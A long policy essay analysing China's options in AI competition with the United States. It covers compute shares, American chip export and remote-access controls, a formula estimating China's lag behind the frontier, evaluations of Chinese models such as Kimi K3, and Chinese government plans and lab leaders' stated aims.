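# China's options in AI competition with the United States: following the frontier, espionage and preventive action

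## The two countries' positions and the choice China faces

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The American companies are ahead, probably by months rather than years, and have several times as many advanced chips. China has to decide whether following American progress or slowing it would serve its interests better.

China can follow the United States in AI or try to slow it down. If it follows, American companies pay for the discoveries and China reproduces their results soon afterwards by learning, copying or stealing. This is cheap but leaves China second. To slow the United States, China could use trade measures, negotiated limits, sabotage or, at the extreme, an attack. This might work where copying fails, but it risks retaliation from a nuclear power whose chips and models Chinese companies currently use.

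### What goes into a frontier model

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not they have been released. In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected partners, but the model was still part of the frontier.

Such a model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on hundreds of billions or more adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model to predict the next token (a fragment of a word) in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the developer measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, repeating this process over trillions of tokens. Further rounds of training use tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics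 and programming.

All this takes compute, meaning the stock of AI chips and the calculations they can do. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, therefore needs 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual yardstick for compute, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. Training the model would take about two months with 20,000 H100s. It would take nearly five years with 760, roughly the number at which the United States now begins to require licences for overseas data centres.

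Algorithms are the methods used to build and train the model. A method that reaches the same result with half the calculation is worth as much as doubling the number of chips, so analysts use the term "effective compute" for compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The other inputs are data and skilled people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter chip controls, ranks compute above all the other inputs, partly because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument about experiments is plausible.

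Some evidence points the other way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful pruning and selection of data. A few benchmarks don't fully measure a model's ability, but the case suggests that performance that was expensive to reach first can be much cheaper to reach again, which is the advantage a follower depends on.

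The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has it can run the model without having trained it. At two bytes per weight, the hypothetical model above takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Two servers with eight H100s each could run a copy. The file does not contain the training data or the methods, so stealing it does not give a thief the ability to make the next model.

### Who has what

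The leading American AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leading Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

The United States has much more compute than China, but estimates of the gap depend on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI hardware, found that in May 2025 about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was located in the United States and 15% in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on chip ownership and puts China's share at around 11%, measured in electrical power. Neither estimate of China's share includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad from foreign owners. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's count,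 up from 63% in early 2024.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. It puts their share of the compute Chinese laboratories could use to train their most advanced models at a third, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, mostly in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk rightly treats its numbers as illustrative, since in April it had estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of all Chinese compute.

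China cannot yet make up the difference with its own chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps estimating that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits and struggle to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities.

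### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States first imposed sweeping restrictions on advanced chips for China in October 2022, closed gaps in them a year later, and then loosened them. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a strong chip but not its best. A rule issued in January set the terms (Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, it limits a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. By May 2026, the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional data in HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

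In November, however, Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain banned outright.

Renting was the larger gap, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of processing power. Linked data centres count together, so splitting a cluster across sites does not avoid the requirement. Most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand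 also need a licence, even if no Chinese company will use them, though buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

How much the rule will hurt China depends on enforcement. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which are a large part of ByteDance's business, and ChinaTalk reads it as not yet covering data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk's model estimates the delay to Chinese frontier compute, not to capability. For every 10% of rented compute that the rule actually stops, the model projects a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would set China back five or six months.

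The same rule removed an export control on the weights of advanced models. BIS had introduced the control in January 2025 but never enforced it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### Who "China" is

About 600,000 US-approved H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, because Beijing restricts imports to push companies towards Chinese processors. ByteDance and Alibaba are plainly keener on American chips than Beijing is. They had applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

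The intelligence services are a third party with their own aims. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned after press reports that a woman he had a relationship with was suspected of spying for China. Nobody has publicly established that she was. But American chip policy hardened after the reports, as HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* describes, and this harms Chinese laboratories.

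Strategic writing tends to overlook this. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats China as a single actor and calls the simplification somewhat accurate. That is reasonable for a missile strike, which only the party leadership could order, but much less so for copying a rival's model, which a company's engineers can start on their own.

### The options, from least to most hostile

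- Learning from what others publish: research papers, code, and open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. This is legal and gives Washington little pretext for retaliation.
- Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also asks Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests that the law is not clear now.
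- Theft of weights, training methods or chip designs, by hacking or through insiders.
- Economic pressure or agreement. China can withhold minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony; its suspended ban on exporting them to the United States was due to come back into force in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It can also bargain for limits on both sides.
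- Covert sabotage. Delaney's examples include cyberattacks on training runs and hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables or damage its grid connection.
- Armed attack, from conventional missiles on data centres up to nuclear detonations at high altitude that would wreck electronics across the continental United States.

The options in the top half of the list are ways to follow the frontier, and those in the bottom half are ways to slow it. An agreement belongs in the bottom half because its purpose is to slow the frontier, although this breaks the ranking by hostility, since a treaty is less hostile than theft. Renting and smuggling chips are not on the list because they support every option in the top half, since even a stolen model needs chips to run on.

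Sabotage or an attack would normally be preventive rather than pre-emptive. A state pre-empts when it believes that an attack on it is imminent and strikes first. It acts preventively when no attack is imminent but it expects its rival to be more dangerous later and would rather fight now. The usual textbook example of pre-emption is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed near the border. The usual example of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Preventive action is harder to justify, both legally and as a matter of prudence, because it rests on a forecast. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both. A Chinese strike on an American data centre to stop a training run would be preventive, unless Beijing believed that the finished model was about to be used against it.

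### What the choice turns on

China's leaders would have to judge whether the lag, the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it, will stay short. They would also have to judge whether a long American lead would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on every rival.

The second worry is mostly about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields, which nobody has built. The fear is that AI systems will take over AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing. A lag measured in months would then be a poor guide to the gap in power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that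 pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's rate.

Analysts disagree about whether even that would be decisive. Some whom Rendall and colleagues survey worry that a superintelligent system could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence, and so nullify the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures could thwart such schemes, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other sceptics point out that even brilliant designs still have to be procured and produced. Delaney adds that an advantage can be decisive, in that the leader is almost certain to win, even if using it would do the leader great harm. If a few dozen Chinese warheads survived, Washington might prefer to leave China alone.

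If China's lag stays shorter than the time the United States needs to turn a lead into power, following is enough. Whether superintelligence would be decisive then hardly matters, because the United States would never have it alone for long. If the lag grows but a long lead brings only wealth and better weapons, China loses ground that it can hope to recover, and preventing that loss does not justify risking war. Preventive action seems worth serious danger only if the lag grows, the lead would be decisive, and the action would really slow the Americans. The thesis of mutual assured AI malfunction, that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, depends on Beijing coming to believe that these conditions hold.

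China could catch up with the United States in model quality and still be far behind in computing power. If Chinese agents stole the best American model tomorrow, the two countries would have the same weights, but the United States would still have the chips to run far more copies of it for weapons design, cyber operations or further AI research.

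## How a country behind keeps up, and how far behind China is

Since 2023, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American frontier with a fraction of the chips. One reason is that developers elsewhere learn roughly how to produce a new capability within a year or so of its appearance, and they get much of this knowledge legally.

### How knowledge reaches a follower

Developers can copy methods directly from research papers. Moonshot, for example, has published a technique that changes how a model's layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its result to a running total, and the next layer receives only the total. In Moonshot's version, a layer receives the results of earlier groups of layers separately and can give them different weights. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, a model built this way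 matched a standard one with 20% less training compute. That is equivalent to having 25% more chips, and five such improvements would triple a developer's effective compute. American companies can use the technique too, but they publish less about their own work. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and compute out of its technical report.

A country that is behind can learn more from open-weight models than from papers, because anyone can inspect the models, run them and train them further. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. China learns little from frontier American models this way. They are closed, while nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI did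 publish the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, two days before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, the larger open model scored about 140 and GPT-5 scored 150. Chinese laboratories probably learn more from each other's open models than from American ones.

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings make a large training run collapse and which published tricks aren't worth using. They cannot legally take documents or trade secrets, but they keep their general skills. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce the non-compete clauses that would stop an engineer from joining a rival. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, moved to ByteDance in 2025 to lead its basic AI research. It is hard to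 measure how many months such moves save.

Developers who are behind also benefit a great deal from just knowing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely available models that reason at length before they answer. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users but announced that it had trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and that more of this training kept improving them. Competitors then knew which line of research to spend their computing power on. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini and 143 for the full o1, which Epoch AI dates to December 2024. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credits DeepSeek with changing direction extremely quickly, ahead of many American companies.

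### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A follower also gains by waiting, and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give a rough idea of how much. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 in March 2023. Two years later, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 131 with about a ninth of the compute, which is roughly a threefold saving each year.

One pair of models is weak evidence, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Google also trained Gemma partly on the outputs of a larger model, and the estimate leaves out that model's compute. Other pairs give very different rates. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking outscored Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, less than nine months after Claude's release, which implies that the compute needed for a given score falls nearly twentyfold a year.

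The best-known systematic estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grows about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so threefold is a reasonable central figure.

### How the supply of chips sets the gap

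The follower still needs chips to use what it learns. China can buy American chips when both governments allow it, rent them abroad or make its own, but each source is under pressure, as described above. Smuggling adds to the supply. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

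Projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, show how much these sources matter. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reproduces them. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China during the year. The ratio would be ten if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about two with large legal exports of good American chips. These ratios count only new chips. The ratio of total stocks changes more slowly because both countries keep using the chips they already have.

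### A formula for the lag

A simple model shows how chips and knowledge combine. Suppose the leader's training compute grows *a*-fold a year and the efficiency of its algorithms grows *g*-fold. After *t* years, its effective compute is (*ag*)ᵗ times what it was at the start. The follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute and learns of new methods *d* years late, so its effective compute is

(*a*ᵗ / *k*) × *g*ᵗ⁻ᵈ = (*ag*)ᵗ / (*k* × *g*ᵈ).

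The follower is therefore behind by a factor of *k* × *g*ᵈ. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *ag* each year, so the leader was at the follower's present level *L* years ago, where (*ag*)ᴸ = *k* × *g*ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives

*L* = (ln *k* + *d* ln *g*) / ln(*ag*).

*k* is about 5, based on the two countries' shares of the world's cluster performance given earlier. With *a* = 5 and *g* = 3, the lag is ln 5 / ln 15 = 0.59 years, or about seven months, if knowledge arrives at once. If it arrives a year late, the lag is (ln 5 + ln 3) / ln 15 = 1 year.

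| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's (*k*) | Lag if knowledge arrives at once | Six months late | A year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 5 | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 13 months | 15 months |
| 31 | 15 months | 18 months | 20 months |

Chip controls affect the lag less than the raw ratios suggest, because the lag depends on the logarithm of *k*. Each doubling of the chip gap adds three months. Keeping methods secret for a year adds five months, as much as tripling the chip gap. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The formula gives 10 to 15 months, so the two estimates overlap between 12 and 15 months.

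The results are not very sensitive to *g*. With *k* = 5 and no delay in knowledge, the lag is about nine months at *g* = 1.8 and six months at *g* = 5.3, the ends of the range from Ho and colleagues. Faster progress in algorithms helps the follower make up for missing chips, but it also means that each month of delay in knowledge sets the follower back further. In the example with a one-year delay, the two effects cancel and the lag is 12 months whatever *g* is. As for *a*, Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3 imply that the largest training runs grew a little more than fourfold a year between early 2023 and early 2025. Setting *a* = 4 lengthens the basic lag from seven months to eight.

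The formula's assumptions matter more than the values of its parameters. They are that *k*, *a* and *g* are constant, that both countries devote the same share of their chips to training, and that a better algorithm helps small and large developers equally. The last is doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress in algorithms appears only at large scale, which would favour whoever has more chips.

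The formula's main weakness is that it treats capability as a function of effective compute alone, when skill, data and imitation evidently matter a good deal too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Under the formula, a gap that size should mean a lag of at least a year, but Kimi's score put it only about seven months behind. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got the same score as Kimi with perhaps three and a half times as much compute.

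### Measured lags

Epoch AI has the longest series measuring the gap. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model was at that level, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The series ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The method depends on release dates and on public benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to. The scores are also imprecise, typically by about three points either way.

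For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly but not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. It finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January, compared with three in an earlier Epoch AI comparison. China looks further behind when the gap is measured in points. The four-month lag corresponds to eight points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress at that rate.

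The two figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the leader goes half a year without a better model and then releases one that scores eight points higher. A day later, a follower at the old level is only one day behind by the calendar, but it still has eight points to make up. The seven-month figure is the better guide to how much work remains.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties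 that best fit all the results. This lets it compare models across 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. The company's technical paper estimates the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the scores were 74% and 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has kept private, they were 44% and 78%.

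Chinese developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models from the best. Either would make China look closer than it is. It is reassuring that CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. But outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the competition. The evaluation also covers only publicly released models, so it leaves out Claude Mythos Preview.

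The gap was smaller by June, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model about as good overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good in cyber operations as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. It again did worse on PortBench, scoring well below Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. This time CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, which scored 80% on PortBench, compared with 42% for GLM-5.2.

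Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar figure for cyber operations in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

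UK AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It may also slightly underrate the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It cautions that the result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The estimate doesn't cover other skills.

### Kimi K3 and unreleased models

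The claim that China had caught up completely dates from 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) rests mainly on rankings by Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers. Kimi K3 ranked ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, building the parts of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* also speaks of "a matter of weeks".

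Other comparisons were less favourable. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that in Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12. Lambert, at Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps three to five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and thought it was at least four, partly because he expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

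The official evidence on Kimi K3 covers only cyber operations. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether Kimi K3 could write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into software, for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It wrote none of the most serious kind, which let an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

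Kimi K3 may be unusually weak at cyber operations, and the evaluators call their results preliminary. But it failed completely at something the leading models manage half the time, so it has not erased their lead. A gap of four to six months in general ability is more believable for July 2026, and none of these evaluations covers models released since then.

All the estimates compare models that evaluators could obtain. American companies sometimes hold back finished models for testing or safety reasons, so the true frontier may be further ahead. A commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the real gap at about six months, arguing that Anthropic had Mythos internally in February 2026, whereas Moonshot probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. His account of Moonshot's timing is a guess, but he is right to count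 unreleased models, which matter most to a government worried about what its rival could do in secret.

A lag of six to eight months fits the formula if *k* is about five and methods spread almost immediately. If *k* is 10, the formula gives a lag of at least ten months, even if methods spread with no delay. Either Chinese laboratories can use more chips than the larger estimates of the gap imply, or they have help that the formula leaves out. The obvious candidate for that help is training on the outputs of American models.

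The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the frontier has advanced 90% faster since April 2024. A country that stays seven months behind is therefore nearly twice as far behind in index points as it would have been at the earlier pace. If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up further, the same seven-month lag will mean an even larger gap.

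### Why following is cheap

The leader pays for failed experiments. If an American company tests ten new training methods at $100 million each and only one works, that method has cost it $1 billion. A Chinese company that learns which one worked can reproduce it for about $100 million. It can also train its model later, when the same capability takes less compute. If efficiency triples each year, waiting seven months nearly halves the compute needed.

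These figures are invented, and the real saving depends on how much the follower learns. A published method lets the follower skip nearly all the failed experiments, while an announcement that something is possible lets it skip only some, because it still has to find out how. The follower also needs researchers good enough to recognise what matters in other people's work, and they keep that skill only by doing their own experiments.

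Chinese companies sell similar ability at lower prices. In UK AISI's tests, one long network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. CAISI found a smaller difference when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since a company may sell at a loss to win customers. Low prices also leave less money for the next model. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI.

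A country may be able to tolerate having weaker models if it puts them to better use. Astral Codex Ten describes a strategy in which China accepts models one to two years behind and relies on its manufacturing strength to build them into robots, drones and weapons sooner than the United States does. Beijing may or may not think this way. The strategy makes sense as long as a somewhat better model brings only a somewhat better result, but it fails if the leader's next model can do something decisive that the follower's model can't do at all.

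### What following cannot provide

A follower with an equally good model still has fewer chips to run it on, and the shortage is worse if the model needs more computation per task to reach its high benchmark scores. Moonshot ran all of Kimi K3's benchmarks at the highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than people use for similar tasks with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz. If a Chinese model needs twice as much computation per task and China has a fifth as many chips as the United States, China can do a tenth as much work. Chips that are serving customers are also unavailable for training.

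A country's ability to follow also depends on what the leader reveals. Chinese laboratories could start work on reasoning models in September 2024 because OpenAI began selling one, o1. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally, the Chinese laboratories would have had to discover the approach themselves or steal it. American companies have commercial reasons to keep releasing models, but they sometimes limit access, as Anthropic did by restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners. In the formula, a leader that hid its new methods for a year would lengthen China's lag from seven months to 12, even if China's access to chips didn't change.

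Following also does not put China ahead by itself. As long as both countries' compute grows at the same rate, the lag in the formula never closes, however quickly knowledge spreads. China would draw level only if its stock of chips grew faster than the American stock for years. If China's stock grew sixfold a year and the American stock fivefold, China would take almost nine years to close a fivefold gap.

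## What China's government and laboratories are aiming at

Staying about seven months behind could be China's strategy, or it could be the best China can do with the chips it has. Official plans show that the government cares most about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. But several heads of the leading laboratories are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they complain that they lack the computing power to get there first.

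### What the government's plans pay for

The fullest official statement of China's aims is the AI Plus plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. The plan is meant to speed up the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It targets a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Policy* essay, points out that it is unclear what this rate measures. If every phone with an AI assistant counts, China could hit the target without much change in how people work.

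The plan also covers model development. The State Council promises support for new model architectures, cheaper training, domestic AI chips and very large computing clusters. It also encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The plan gives no spending figures, and leaves ministries and local governments to find the money through procurement, state investment and long-term "patient capital". It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

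Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a sceptical article from an AI news publication, emphasises this omission, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. An adoption plan like AI Plus would focus on farm machinery and elder care even if another part of the government were racing for superintelligence.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, is a better guide to the government's aims because it covers science and defence as well as the economy until 2030. The draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. After encouraging work on agents, robots and swarms, the planners promise in half a sentence to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can be translated as "artificial general intelligence"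 or "general-purpose AI".

The phrase used in China's 15th Five-Year Plan can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI. *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the policy consultancy Trivium China, calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But a commenter in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says Chinese AI plans have contained the phrase since 2017, and the Politburo, the party's top leadership, used it in April 2023. The wording was therefore less new than it looked, and Trivium China reads the word "explore" as a hedge. A less noticed part of the plan, under brain research, refers to building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan sets no deadline or budget for either goal.

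The plan's targets look too modest for a crash programme. It calls for China's public and private spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year after inflation, or about 40% over five years. That spending grew by 9.1% in 2025, while the compute used in the largest AI training runs has been growing about fourfold every year. Of the plan's 20 headline indicators, the closest to AI is the share of GDP from the digital economy's core industries, which is meant to rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. Even if total spending grows modestly, a lot of money could still shift towards AI.

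The plan's strongest language concerns self-reliance. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) links its promise of "extraordinary measures" to a bid for global leadership in AI and other fields, but the passage itself lists integrated circuits, machine tools, instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. According to Trivium China, an article in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, explains the phrase by pointing to the subsidies and localisation requirements in American and European chip laws. This is industrial policy, and better domestic chips would help China equally whether it was pursuing AI adoption or racing the United States.

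A follow-up plan for industry gives a better idea of what officials count as success. In a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* sets out plans to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and to have manufacturers make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. The target for models concerns how widely companies use them, regardless of how the models rank in the world.

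China's leaders talk about AI in much the same way. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi described AI as a new engine of growth, praised open source and insisted that AI must always stay under human control (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). None of his four proposals mentioned AGI or superintelligence. The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang made similar points in November. Xi repeated the point about human control to Trump on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

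In October, the party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines that combine wider adoption of AI with risk monitoring and emergency response. VOA's account of them, *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, uses "super intelligence" throughout only because the Trump administration uses that name for AI in general, so its wording is not evidence that Chinese officials use the term.

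### What the laboratory heads want

Chinese companies are more ambitious than the government's plans. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive, but was only a starting point toward the ultimate goal of a superintelligence that improves itself and surpasses people in all areas. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Wu was selling cloud services, and about $18 billion a year is far less than the hundreds of billions that American companies are spending. Even so, he was willing to name superintelligence as a goal in public.

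Wu may be unusual, since jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The same post also gives some evidence to the contrary. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Many theorists expect superintelligence to arise this way. But a company short of researchers and chips might automate its research just to save money.

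Few of these people expect to lead soon. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had no more than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. His main reason was compute. He said OpenAI could devote a great deal of it to research on future models, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the same audience that the gap might be widening. Both men would benefit from a larger supply of chips, so their forecasts aren't neutral.

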